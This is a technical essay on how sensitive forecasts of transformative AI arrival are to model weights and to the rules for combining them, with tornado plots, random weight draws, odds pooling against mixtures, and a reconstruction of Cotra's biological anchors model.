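A table of everyone's results is readable with eight respondents, but it would not be with eighty, and it still would not show which weight matters most. A tornado plot shows that, and the standard way to make one, from SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), is to vary one input while holding every other input at its base value.

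When this method is applied to weights, changing one means rescaling the others in proportion, as in a weight sweep. For example, *Data Balancing Strategies*, a 2025 survey of methods for evening out training data, starts with five criteria weighted 0.2 each, changes each weight in turn to 0.1 and 0.3, and rescales the other four.

For Epoch AI's models, let each weight run from the lowest that any respondent gave to the highest. For biological anchors that means 0.14 to 0.83. The other four models average 24.1% by 2100, so the ends of the bar are:

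0.14 × 78% + 0.86 × 24.1% = 32%

0.83 × 78% + 0.17 × 24.1% = 69%

The full plot repeats this for the other weights and for the two earlier years. Each cell shows the combined probability at the lowest weight and then at the highest, and the rows are ordered by the length of their bars for 2100.

| Weight that moves | By 2100 (base 51%) | By 2050 (base 29%) | By 2030 (base 6.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
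| Biological anchors, 0.14 to 0.83 | 32% → 69% | 16% → 41% | 5.1% → 7.4% |
| Semi-informative priors, 0.08 to 0.50 | 60% → 42% | 34% → 23% | 6.4% → 6.2% |
| Phase transitions, 0.04 to 0.29 | 55% → 46% | 32% → 26% | 6.8% → 5.8% |
| Insights-based model, 0 to 0.15 | 52% → 47% | 29% → 26% | 6.4% → 6.0% |
| Whole brain emulation, 0 to 0.07 | 50% → 53% | 29% → 29% | 6.5% → 6.1% |

For 2100, the bar for biological anchors is twice as long as the next longest and covers almost the entire range of the eight respondents. All the bars are shorter for 2050 and very short for 2030, when their order also changes. Semi-informative priors drops from second place to last because its 6% forecast for 2030 is almost the same as the combined forecast.

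Some bars run in the opposite direction. More weight on the brain emulation model raises the probability of arrival by 2100 but slightly lowers the probability by 2030, because that model assigns a very low probability to an early arrival and a higher probability to a late one than any other model does. A tornado plot for one date therefore doesn't show the effects of the weights at other dates, so an analyst should draw one for each date of interest.

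O'Reilly's *Figuring Out What Is Important* recommends using such a plot to decide what to discuss, since inputs near the bottom aren't worth the time to argue about. By that rule, Epoch AI's staff should have discussed biological anchors and not brain emulation.

### What the bars leave out

The length of a bar in the tornado plot depends on both how much the model matters and how far the analyst moves its weight. For some purposes, moving every weight by the same amount gives a fairer comparison. Raising each weight in turn by 0.1 changes the probability of AI arriving by 2100 by +5.4 points for biological anchors, −4.3 for semi-informative priors, +3.8 for brain emulation, −3.7 for the insights-based model and −3.6 for phase transitions. Brain emulation ranks third on this measure, but its bar is short because all eight respondents gave it little weight. Epoch AI explains that they did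 so because current AI progress has little to do with simulating brains and the model's projections of computing power had not held up. If all eight were wrong about that, the weight would matter a great deal.

Using the lowest and highest answers also gives one unusual person a lot of influence. SmartOrg recommends a low value that the truth has a 10% chance of falling below and a high value that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. Eight answers are too few to estimate those values well, but dropping the most extreme answer at each end is a rough substitute. Biological anchors then ranges from 0.40 to 0.76, and its bar shrinks from 37 points to 19. It is still the longest bar, so the ranking depends less on the extreme answers than the lengths do.

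The bars also overlap, which is a more serious problem. The five bars for 2100 add up to about 72 points, but the highest and lowest respondents are only 36 points apart. Respondents who gave more weight to biological anchors generally gave less to semi-informative priors, and the correlation between these two weights across the eight respondents is −0.85, partly because each person's weights must sum to 1. The two longest bars therefore largely show the same disagreement. Awotwe, Paulden and colleagues (2016) report the general problem in health economics in *PROBABILISTIC ONE-WAY SENSITIVITY ANALYSIS*, where they explain that conventional tornado diagrams give biased results if the inputs are correlated.

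SmartOrg handles correlated inputs by moving them together and giving them one bar. In its worked example, a maker of diagnostic devices links the price trends of four products, and their joint bar is second from the top for the strategy of keeping the existing product range. For Epoch AI's forecast, the natural joint bar is the total weight on inside-view models, which would replace five separate bars. Raising that weight from 0.21 to 0.84 raises the probability of AI arriving by 2100 from 32% to 69%.

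Specialists in sensitivity analysis have a broader complaint that moving one input at a time explores very little of the space of possible inputs. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a cube whose sides are the ranges of three inputs. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time never gets near the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. All the points tested lie within a ball that touches the cube's faces and fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the ball fills a quarter of one percent. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers on the value of flexibility in investment projects and found that they relied heavily on one-at-a-time methods.

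Saltelli and colleagues allow an exception for models that are known to be linear. For any given year, a mixture is linear in its weights, so no combination of weights can give a more extreme result than the single models do. For 2100, the lowest and highest single-model results are 15% and 88%.

The median, unlike the probabilities, follows a curve as the weights change. Kozlova and Yeomans note that a tornado diagram cannot show such curves because it plots only two results per input. A spider plot can show them because it draws the result as a line over several values of each input. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends using both, with the tornado diagram for many inputs and the spider plot for detail on a few. For arrival dates, it makes sense to use a tornado diagram for the probabilities and a full sweep of the weights for the median.

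### Leaving out one model

The simplest check on a weighted average is to remove each component in turn and rescale the rest. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, which scores countries on a weighted set of indicators, includes a check of this kind that records how the countries' ranks change when one indicator disappears. With Epoch AI's average weights, removing one model gives:

| Model removed | By 2050 | By 2100 |
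|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 51.1% |
| Biological anchors | 11% | 24.1% |
| Semi-informative priors | 36% | 63.1% |
| Phase transitions | 33% | 56.8% |
| Insights-based model | 29% | 52.2% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% | 49.9% |

Without biological anchors, the models give less than a one-in-four chance of TAI this century. Apart from a small contribution from brain emulation, biological anchors is the only source of support in the combined forecast for an arrival before 2100, so lowering its weight a little is not enough for a reader who rejects its assumptions altogether.

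The change in the bottom row is smaller. Removing brain emulation, which has 3% of the weight, lowers the combined probability of TAI by 2100 by one point, from just above 50% to just below. There is a decent case for removing this model, since it forecasts the simulation of a brain and not TAI as such. The conclusion that TAI is "more likely than not this century" therefore depends on including the least trusted model on the list, but the one-point change looks important only because it crosses 50%.

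### Drawing whole sets of weights at random

Analysts can also change all the weights at once, at random and many times over, instead of moving one at a time. *Simulation techniques for the sensitivity analysis of multi-criteria decision models* (1997) proposed this for decisions that depend on several weighted criteria. Today the random weights usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that sum to 1. The analyst picks a central set of weights, w, and a concentration, κ. The higher κ is, the closer the draws stay to w.

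*PECR* (2026), a method for ranking security flaws in computer networks, uses concentrations of 20, 50 and 100 for broad, moderate and narrow tests, with 10,000 draws each. In the broad test, at least half of the draws kept nine or more of the original top ten flaws. The least stable of the ten dropped out in 42% of draws, so a particular claim based on a ranking can be unstable even when the ranking is stable overall.

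For a mixture, nobody needs to run the simulation to learn how widely the results will scatter. The Dirichlet distribution has a simple formula for the variance of a weighted sum:

variance of F(t) = (w1·F1(t)² + ... + wn·Fn(t)² − F(t)²) / (κ + 1)

The expression in the large bracket measures how much the models disagree about year t, and κ + 1 measures how firmly the analyst holds to the central weights. The square root of the result is the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. For 2100, the bracket is about 858, so the standard deviation is 6.4 points at κ = 20, 4.1 at κ = 50 and 2.9 at κ = 100.

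The eight respondents' actual results for 2100 have a standard deviation of 12 points, so the forecast is less robust than those figures make it look. The weights vary enough to produce that spread only when κ is about 5, far below PECR's "broad" setting. With that κ, the standard deviation is 7.5 points for 2050 and less than one point for 2030. An analyst who took κ from another field would have understated the disagreement within one small research group by about half.

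Another option is to treat every possible set of weights as equally likely. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026) does this for ratings of positioning, navigation and timing systems, and warns that some of these sets put nearly all the weight on one category. For Epoch AI's models, the combined probability by 2100 would then average 44%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The staff's own answers are spread almost as widely, so their expertise did little to narrow the range. Their answers centre on a higher probability because most of the staff favoured biological anchors.

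Whatever the concentration, random draws test the forecast under weights that somebody might choose, but do not estimate how likely those weights are to be right. PECR describes its draws as stress scenarios rather than a distribution of anyone's beliefs, and that description also suits draws used to test AI forecasts.

### Dividing the variance among the weights

Once all the weights vary together, an analyst may still want to know which of them drives the result. The standard tools are Sobol' indices, which Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, showed how to compute by random sampling. The first-order index of an input is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned that input's true value. The total index is the share that would remain if somebody learned every input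 except that one. In symbols, with Y as the result, Xi as the input and X−i as all the others:

first-order index = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

total index = E[Var(Y | X−i)] / Var(Y)

These indices are easy to interpret when inputs are independent. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, explain that the usual interpretation fails when inputs depend on each other, and weights that sum to 1 are an extreme case. Fixing four of the five weights also fixes the fifth, so every total index is zero, which taken at face value would mean that no weight matters. The first-order indices instead overstate how much the weights matter. For 2100, with Dirichlet draws around Epoch AI's average weights, they add up to almost 160%, because knowing one weight also gives information about the others.

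Iooss and Prieur recommend Shapley effects, which come from a rule in game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose somebody reveals the five weights one at a time in a random order, and each weight gets credit for the variance that revealing it removes. A weight's Shapley effect is its average credit over all 120 possible orders. These effects are never negative and add up to 100%.

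| Model | Average weight | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 85% | 0% | 48% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 44% | 0% | 27% |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 5% | 0% | 4% |

The concentration κ cancels out of every figure here, so the table holds for both narrow and broad tests, but it does depend on the central weights. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, stress that the indices are useful only if they change little when the assumed distribution of the inputs changes. These indices change a lot if all sets of weights are equally likely. The first-order index of biological anchors falls from 85% to 28%, and that of brain emulation rises from 5% to 47%, the highest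 of the five models. Brain emulation rises for the same reason as it did when every weight moved by 0.1.

For a combined forecast with five components, these methods probably add little to the joint bar for inside-view models. They would be more useful with twenty components, or for studying the median.

Kozlova and Yeomans describe a simpler method, Monte Carlo filtering, which is useful when the question has a yes-or-no answer. The analyst sorts the draws by outcome and compares the inputs in the two groups. The eight respondents can serve as a small example. The three whose median falls before 2100 all gave biological anchors a weight of at least 0.68 and semi-informative priors at most 0.15. The other five gave biological anchors at most 0.49 and semi-informative priors at least 0.20. The two groups' weights on phase transitions overlap. Filtering takes a minute and identifies the same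 disagreement as the other methods.

### Could eight people settle it?

One can resample the eight respondents' real opinions instead of inventing opinions with random draws from a Dirichlet distribution. This means drawing eight respondents from the eight with replacement, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all, averaging their forecasts, and repeating the process many times. The spread of those averages shows how much the result depends on who happened to answer.

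The eight probabilities for 2100 average 52%. Epoch AI's average weights give 51%, because the printed averages differ slightly from the plain averages of the printed rows. Biological anchors, for example, has 0.50 in one and 0.52 in the other. The standard error, which is the typical scatter of such an average, is a little over 4 points. A 95% interval runs from about 42% to 62%, and roughly a third of resampled groups would put the median after 2100.

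Eight people are therefore too few to settle whether the median falls this century. With opinions this far apart, distinguishing an average of 52% from 50% at the usual confidence level would take about 150 respondents. The 4-point error is probably an underestimate, because the calculation treats the eight as independent draws from some larger group, but they were colleagues who had discussed the same models. A larger survey would still measure only what such people think of the models.

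Removing a single respondent changes the average. It falls to 49.6% without Respondent 3, who trusted biological anchors most, and rises to 54.7% without Respondent 5, who trusted them least.

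## Does the combining rule matter more than the weights?

Epoch AI warned that its combined forecast from the explicit models was sensitive to the weights, "and even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". The choice of combining rule does matter more than the weights for some rules, but not for the two that Epoch AI used, at least for the three dates in its tables.

### Four rules applied to the same two models

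This example reuses models A and B from the weight sweep, which have medians of 4 and 40 years. The weight on A is w. The mixture averages the two models' probabilities for each year, as before.

The weighted geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, O = F / (1 − F), so that 20% becomes 0.25. It then multiplies the odds, with the weights as exponents, and turns the result back into a probability:

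O(t) = OA(t)^w · OB(t)^(1 − w)

F(t) = O(t) / (1 + O(t))

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. Quantile averaging works on dates instead. If QA(p) is the date by which A gives a probability p of arrival, the combined date for that probability is:

Q(p) = w·QA(p) + (1 − w)·QB(p)

Density multiplication takes the probability that each model assigns to arrival in a particular year, multiplies the two, and rescales the result by a constant c so that everything sums to 1. In its simple form it has no weights:

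f(t) = c·fA(t)·fB(t)

The table shows what each rule makes of A and B. The last two columns use equal weights.

| Rule | Median, w = 0.2 | Median, w = 0.5 | Median, w = 0.8 | Chance within 3 years | Chance of more than 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 27.3 | 10.4 | 5.3 | 22.8% | 17.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 20.2 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 16.0% | 0.4% |
| Averaged quantiles | 32.8 | 22.0 | 11.2 | 9.0% | 15.1% |
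| Multiplied densities | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 43.6% | 0.001% |

Raising A's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the median by about 22 years under the mixture and quantile averaging, and by about 14 under the odds rule. At any fixed weight in that range, switching among these three rules moves the median by at most 13 years, so the weights matter more than the rule. If multiplication is included as a fourth rule, the rule matters more at a weight of 0.2, where the median ranges from 3.6 to 32.8 years depending on the rule.

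The rules also differ in how much their sensitivity depends on the starting weight. With averaged quantiles, each percentage point of weight moves the median by 0.36 years, whatever the starting weight. At a weight of 0.2, each point moves it by 0.52 years under the odds rule and 0.69 under the mixture. Those figures fall to 0.21 and 0.31 at a weight of 0.5, and to 0.11 and 0.09 at 0.8.

Multiplication correctly gives a median of 3.6 years, which is earlier than either model's own median. A and B each have a roughly constant yearly chance of arrival, and multiplying their densities adds the two rates. If A and B instead described two independent routes to TAI, the median time until the first one succeeded would also be 3.6 years.

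The mixture and the odds rule give exactly the same median at w = 0.5, as they do for any two models with equal weights. At the mixture's median, the two models' probabilities average 50%, so if A has reached 83.5%, B must be at 16.5%. The corresponding odds, about 5.06 and 0.198, are reciprocals, so their geometric mean is 1, which is a probability of 50%. With unequal weights, or with three or more models, the two medians generally differ.

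### How one model can veto a date

Two combining rules can give similar medians but very different probabilities in the tails. Suppose one model gives a 20% chance of TAI within three years and another gives 0.1%. With equal weights, the mixture gives 10%. The odds rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, 0.25 and 0.001, which is about 0.0158, or a probability of 1.6%. If the lower figure drops to 0.001%, the mixture stays at 10%, but the odds rule falls to 0.16%.

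Under logarithmic pooling, which includes the odds rule, any member with a positive weight can rule out an outcome for the whole group by assigning it zero probability. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect, and no member of a linear pool has such a veto. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes logarithmic pooling's behaviour more favourably, as taking experts seriously when they assign low probabilities. This is desirable if the low probability rests on knowledge, but for TAI it may just as easily come from the tail of a fitted curve that nobody examined closely.

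The veto also applies to late arrival dates. B gives a 35% chance that TAI takes more than 60 years, while A gives 0.003%, and the odds rule combines them into 0.4%. If B instead gives a 60% chance that TAI never arrives, the odds rule reduces that chance to zero for any positive weight on A, because A's curve eventually reaches 100%. With a weight of 0.1 on A, the odds rule gives a median of 57 years, while the mixture has no finite median. Quantile averaging has the opposite problem. This version of B has no finite median, so the combined median is infinite even if B's weight is 1%.

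Applying the odds rule year by year has a less obvious problem. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay against the rule, describes three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The odds rule gives every event 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. A commenter replied that the probabilities can be rescaled, but then the probability of an event depends on which other events somebody asked about.

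Something similar happens with arrival-date curves. A gives a 14.6% chance of arrival between 10 and 20 years from now, B gives 13.4%, and the mixture gives 14%. The odds curve rises from 48% to 78% over the same decade, so it gives 30%, about twice what either model does. The effect is much stronger when the forecasts are narrow. For the two bell curves used earlier, centred on 4 and 40 years with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the odds rule puts 95% of the probability between 9 and 11 years from now, a period to which each model gives less than one chance in three million.

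In the same example, moving A's weight from 0.51 to 0.49 makes the mixture's median more than 23 years later but shifts the odds median only from 9.9 to 10.1 years. Low sensitivity to the weights can therefore be a sign of a bad combination, so apparent stability in a weight sweep is the wrong reason to choose a rule.

Real survey data can make the odds rule unusable. When Adamczewski tried it on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in nearly every year, which forced the combined figure to 0 or 1. Clipping extreme forecasts first avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the clipping limits. Very roughly, the plain average of probabilities matched the odds rule with every forecast clipped to between 10% and 90%. Adamczewski considered this clipping extreme because the survey had asked about those two probabilities.

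### Epoch AI's forecasts under other rules

The next table shows how much of this appears in published forecasts. It compares the odds rule with the mixture, using the probabilities in Epoch AI's table of explicit models. The ranges show how the results vary across the eight staff members' weights.

| Year | Mixture, average weights | Odds rule, average weights | Mixture, range over eight people | Odds rule, range over eight people |
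|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6% | 6% | 5–7% | 4–7% |
| 2050 | 29% | 24% | 16–41% | 13–39% |
| 2100 | 51% | 51% | 33–69% | 31–70% |

Switching the combining rule changes each respondent's figure by at most about five percentage points, while using a different respondent's weights can change the 2050 figure by 25 points and the 2100 figure by more than 35. The same three respondents have a median before 2100 under both rules. The rule has little effect because none of the models gives a very extreme probability for these dates. The lowest is 1%, from the brain emulation model, which has almost no weight.

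Quantile averaging gives a later median than the published mixture. Epoch AI lists the medians of three models only as "after 2100" or "after 3000", but even if those medians are set to 2100 and 3000, the weighted average of the five is 2102, compared with 2089 for the mixture. The true average must be later, possibly by centuries. The insights-based model has 3% of the weight, so each extra thousand years on its median would add 30 years to the combined median. With Respondent 7's weights, which give that model 0.15, the combined median can't be earlier than 2211. Epoch AI's warning is therefore fair if averaging dates is a reasonable method, but it probably isn't for models with tails this long.

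Adamczewski met the same difficulty in the survey. Respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. Their median answer was 70 years, and their mean answer was 784,000 years. Using the median across respondents avoids this problem, and it gives the same curve whether one takes it over probabilities or over years.

The judgment-based forecasts depend less on the combining rule, as Epoch AI also noted. Epoch AI's odds rule gave a median of 2045, as does averaging the five medians with the same weights. The mixture and the odds rule both give a 57% chance of arrival by 2050. Atkinson recombined the individual Samotsvety forecasts with the odds rule for the review and found the results "pretty similar" to the team's own aggregate. Only the late end of the forecast changes much, with a 90% chance of arrival by 2107 under the published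 odds rule and by 2140 when the dates are averaged.

*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* shows a larger effect. It combines three forecasts, from a survey of AI researchers, biological anchors and semi-informative priors, in two ways. The first gives a 19% chance of arrival by 2036, 39% by 2060 and 74% by 2100, which matches a mixture that gives narrower forecasts more weight. The second gives 8%, 27% and 77%, which matches multiplying the probability densities. The chance by 2036 is less than half as high under the second method, while the chance by 2100 is only three percentage points higher.

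The critique then repeated the exercise with a different curve for each forecast, one that is nearly flat between a first and a last possible date. The second method now gave 18%, 41% and 80%, the same as the biological anchors forecast. Multiplying flat densities keeps only the years that all of them allow. The biological anchors range lay inside the other two, so the other forecasts had no influence. The shape of the fitted curve, which nobody had argued for, changed the 2036 figure from 8% to 18%.

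### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Epidemiologists and forecasting researchers have studied the choice between mixtures and quantile averages more closely than AI forecasters have. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the two have the same mean but the quantile average always has the lower variance. With A and B weighted equally, both combinations have a mean of 32 years, but the standard deviation is 49 years for the mixture and 32 years for the quantile average.

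Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the formula behind the difference. With μi and σi as each model's mean and standard deviation, and μ as the combined mean, the variance of a mixture is:

σ² = Σ wi·σi² + Σ wi·(μi − μ)²

Quantile averaging drops the second sum, which measures how far apart the models are. For two bell curves, it just averages the centres and the widths. The forecasts centred on 4 and 40 years become one centred on 22 years with a standard deviation of 3, which would still be 3 if the centres were 400 years apart. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* explains that leaving out the variation between models assumes that it is sampling error.

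Howerton and colleagues tested that assumption with simulated epidemics, using four models that disagreed about whether immunity wears off. The total number of cases depended on which side was right, and the mixture scored better than the quantile average on 84% of simulated outcomes, because the quantile average concentrated probability between the two real possibilities. The height of the epidemic's peak hardly depended on immunity, and the models differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spreads. For peak height, the quantile average scored better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates.

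Models of TAI look much more like the first case. Biological anchors and semi-informative priors give different dates because they start from different ideas of what determines the date, not because of noise in measuring the same thing. The distance between their dates is therefore part of the uncertainty, and the combined forecast should keep it.

Evidence from human experts also favours the mixture. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) used 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 questions with known answers. A standard test rejected the quantile average as statistically accurate in 28 studies and the equally weighted mixture in two. At a much stricter threshold, the counts were 15 and one. The averaged medians had a typical relative error of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the mixture. Cooke does consider quantile averaging appropriate for interpolation.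 For example, if experts have estimated how widely a pollutant spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres, averaging the quantiles gives a sensible estimate for 15.

### Should Cotra have multiplied the anchors?

The biological anchors report estimates the computing power a transformative AI system would need by averaging the distributions from several frameworks. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected to this approach, which he called ecumenical. He argued that the frameworks contradict one another even though they all measure the same quantity in principle, and that averaging them throws away the information that they have to agree. A pure Bayesian with several uncertain measurements of one value would instead multiply the distributions and rescale the result.

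Roodman acknowledged that if two bell curves barely overlap, their product can, oddly, sit in the empty stretch between them, because it centres on the least unlikely value. The product is another bell curve, whose centre is the average of the two centres, weighted by the inverse of each variance. The curves at 4 and 40 years would give a centre of 5.4 years, close to the narrower one. But Roodman wanted Cotra to ask what would reconcile the frameworks, more than to do a mechanical calculation. He came to favour a single model that represents two levels of training. One level corresponds to training a network, or to an animal learning during its life, and the other to researchers' search for a good design, or to evolution.

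Commenters on the review replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses. Cotra gives some probability to the first transformative system resembling one anchor and some to its resembling another. The first such system can't need both only short training tasks and very long ones, so multiplying the anchors' distributions has no meaning. One commenter added that Cotra treated the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound, not a best estimate. She could have reduced it by a factor to account for how much more efficient human engineers are than evolution, but she left it as it was.

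Who is right depends on where the distributions come from. According to Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, multiplying suits people who start from the same background beliefs and then each receive separate, private evidence. If several such experts start much lower and all arrive at 90%, the group should end up above 90%, because together they know more than any of them does alone. The shared starting point must be counted only once, and it can change the result a lot. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both arrive at 25% on independent evidence. The combined answer is 10% if they started from 50%, and 50% if they started from 10%.

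Neither the anchors nor the models in Epoch AI's review meet this condition, because they draw on overlapping evidence about computing and the history of technology. Multiplying them would count that evidence more than once. For example, if model A is entered twice, multiplication halves its median from 4 years to 2, although no evidence has been added. The other three rules leave the median at 4 years.

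The commenters seem right about the arithmetic, but Roodman's wider complaint is harder to dismiss. A mixture makes it easy to give a framework a weight of 0.1 instead of working out whether it is compatible with the others. An upper bound also isn't really a hypothesis about the required computing power until somebody adjusts it. If two frameworks turn out to be noisy estimates of the same number, forecasters should combine the evidence from both into a single component before assigning weights.

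### Models by mixture, forecasters by odds

Epoch AI's mixture treats the models' assumptions as competing alternatives. For the forecasters, Epoch used the odds rule because each forecaster had already considered everything they knew. Ten more years without TAI would show the difference between these two cases. In a mixture of A and B, A's weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.17, because A gave an 18% chance of a wait that long and B gave 84%. The mixture's median arrival date would move to 29 years after the end of those ten years.

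With forecasters, one might instead want what Dietrich and List call external Bayesianity, which means that if everybody receives the same news, updating before or after combining the forecasts gives the same result. The odds rule has this property for a single yes-or-no question, which is one of the main arguments for it, but loses it when applied separately to every year of an arrival curve. If A and B each update on the ten quiet years and an analyst then combines their forecasts at equal weights, the median is 10.4 years further on, compared with 8.2 years if the analyst combines them first and then updates.

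A weighted product of densities does keep the property, as *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proves in general:

f(t) = c·fA(t)^w · fB(t)^(1 − w)

For A and B it gives 7.3 years at equal weights, 14.3 years at a weight of 0.2 and 4.9 years at 0.8. Two analysts who both say they combine forecasts "geometrically" can therefore get results three years apart, depending on whether they apply the weights to the cumulative curve or to the density.

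The practical case for the odds rule rests on its record with short-range questions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that logarithmic pooling typically beats linear pooling on real data. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an unweighted average of probabilities had a Brier score of 0.138 (the mean squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better), and the odds rule had 0.130. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.122 and 0.116, so changing the weights helped about twice as much as changing the rule. But these questions were about single events, so the results offer only limited support for applying the odds rule to whole curves.

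## Did the weights matter in the biological anchors forecast?

The biological anchors model, which had half of the weight in Epoch AI's combination of models, is itself a mixture. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) made six estimates of the computation required for transformative AI and gave each a weight. Many forecasters now think the resulting median, 2052, was much too late. The weights did little to make it late, but they had more effect on the chances of a very early or very late arrival.

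### Six estimates of the computation needed

Each of Cotra's anchors is a probability distribution over the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations) needed to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

| Anchor | Yardstick | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 0.05 |
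| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 0.20 |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 0.10 |
| Medium horizon | The same network as for the short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 0.30 |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 0.15 |
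| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 0.10 |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | none | 0.10 |

The horizon is how long a system must act before its trainers can tell whether a change improved it. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run a company might need months for each lesson, and each lesson uses computation.

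Cotra set the weights partly from the top down. She estimated about a 90% chance that the evolution anchor, or one requiring less compute, would be enough, and about an 80% chance for the long horizon anchor or one requiring less. She gave the three anchors requiring the least compute 35% between them and the medium horizon anchor 30%. That left about 15% for the long horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor.

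If 10^23 FLOP were enough to train a transformative system, some company would probably have built one already, so Cotra cut off the low end of each distribution. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short horizon anchor's, and she gave both anchors less weight as a result.

Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report gives the short horizon a weight of 0.15 and the long horizon 0.20. Part 3 of the report reverses these weights and gives reasons for each, so the summary seems to have swapped them. The summary also lists slightly different medians, such as 10^37 for the long horizon.

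### From computation to dates

To get dates, Cotra estimated how much computation the best-funded project could afford each year. In her spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and that amount doubles every 2.5 years. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and its cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. All of these trends have limits. For example, better algorithms can reduce the short horizon's requirement at most a hundredfold, and the evolution anchor's at most 100,000-fold.

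For any year, each anchor then has a probability that its requirement is affordable, so a weight on an amount of computation becomes, unchanged, a weight on an arrival-date distribution. (Strictly, the curve dates the moment when somebody could afford to train the system. Building and deploying it could take longer.)

The model is simple enough to rebuild roughly from these inputs. The version used below gives every anchor a bell curve over the logarithm of its FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and runs each trend at full speed from 2025 until it hits its ceiling. The width is a guess that happens to reproduce the published results well:

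| | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 8% | 18% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Reconstruction | 8% | 19% | 52% | 80% | 2049 |

For 2036, the sum over the anchors, in the order of the first table, is:

0.05 × 80% + 0.20 × 46% + 0.10 × 18% + 0.30 × 14% + 0.15 × 1% + 0.10 × 0% = 19%

The "none of these" weight adds nothing to the probability of TAI this century, because Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century in that case. Her spreadsheet lowers this weight from 10% to 3% by 2100 to allow for a breakthrough, which raises the probability slightly. The reconstruction keeps the weight at 10%.

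With all the weight on one anchor, the reconstructed median is 2029 for the lifetime anchor, 2037 for the short horizon, 2044 for both the genome and the medium horizon, 2063 for the long horizon and 2078 for evolution. The anchors' medians span a factor of ten trillion in computation but only 49 years in dates, because the amount of computation that is affordable grows exponentially.

### Changing only the weights

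*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the high and low anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium horizon would barely change the model's estimates. The reconstruction can test this claim, along with some other sets of weights. All rows except the second-to-last keep a weight of 0.10 for "none of these".

| Weights | By 2036 | Median | By 2100 |
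|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 19% | 2049 | 80% |
| Short and long horizon swapped | 17% | 2051 | 79% |
| Equal weights on all six anchors | 24% | 2049 | 79% |
| Medium horizon only | 13% | 2047 | 85% |
| Short horizon removed | 13% | 2054 | 78% |
| "None of these" raised to 0.25 | 16% | 2056 | 67% |
| Evolution raised to 0.57 | 8% | 2070 | 62% |

The claim holds for the median. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor moves the median two years earlier, and removing "none of these" as well moves it five years earlier in total. Giving all six anchors equal weight doesn't change it.

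Cotra gave the medium horizon a weight of 0.30, the anchors below it a total of 0.35, and the anchors above it, together with "none of these", also 0.35. The 50% mark therefore falls halfway through the medium horizon's weight. If the anchors did not overlap, the median requirement of the whole mixture would be the medium horizon's median, 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

The early and late probabilities are less stable. With only the medium horizon, the chance of TAI by 2030 drops from 8% to under 3%, because nearly all of the 8% came from the lifetime and short horizon anchors. The weights on those two anchors hardly affect the headline date, but they matter to a reader deciding whether to prepare for TAI within ten years of the report.

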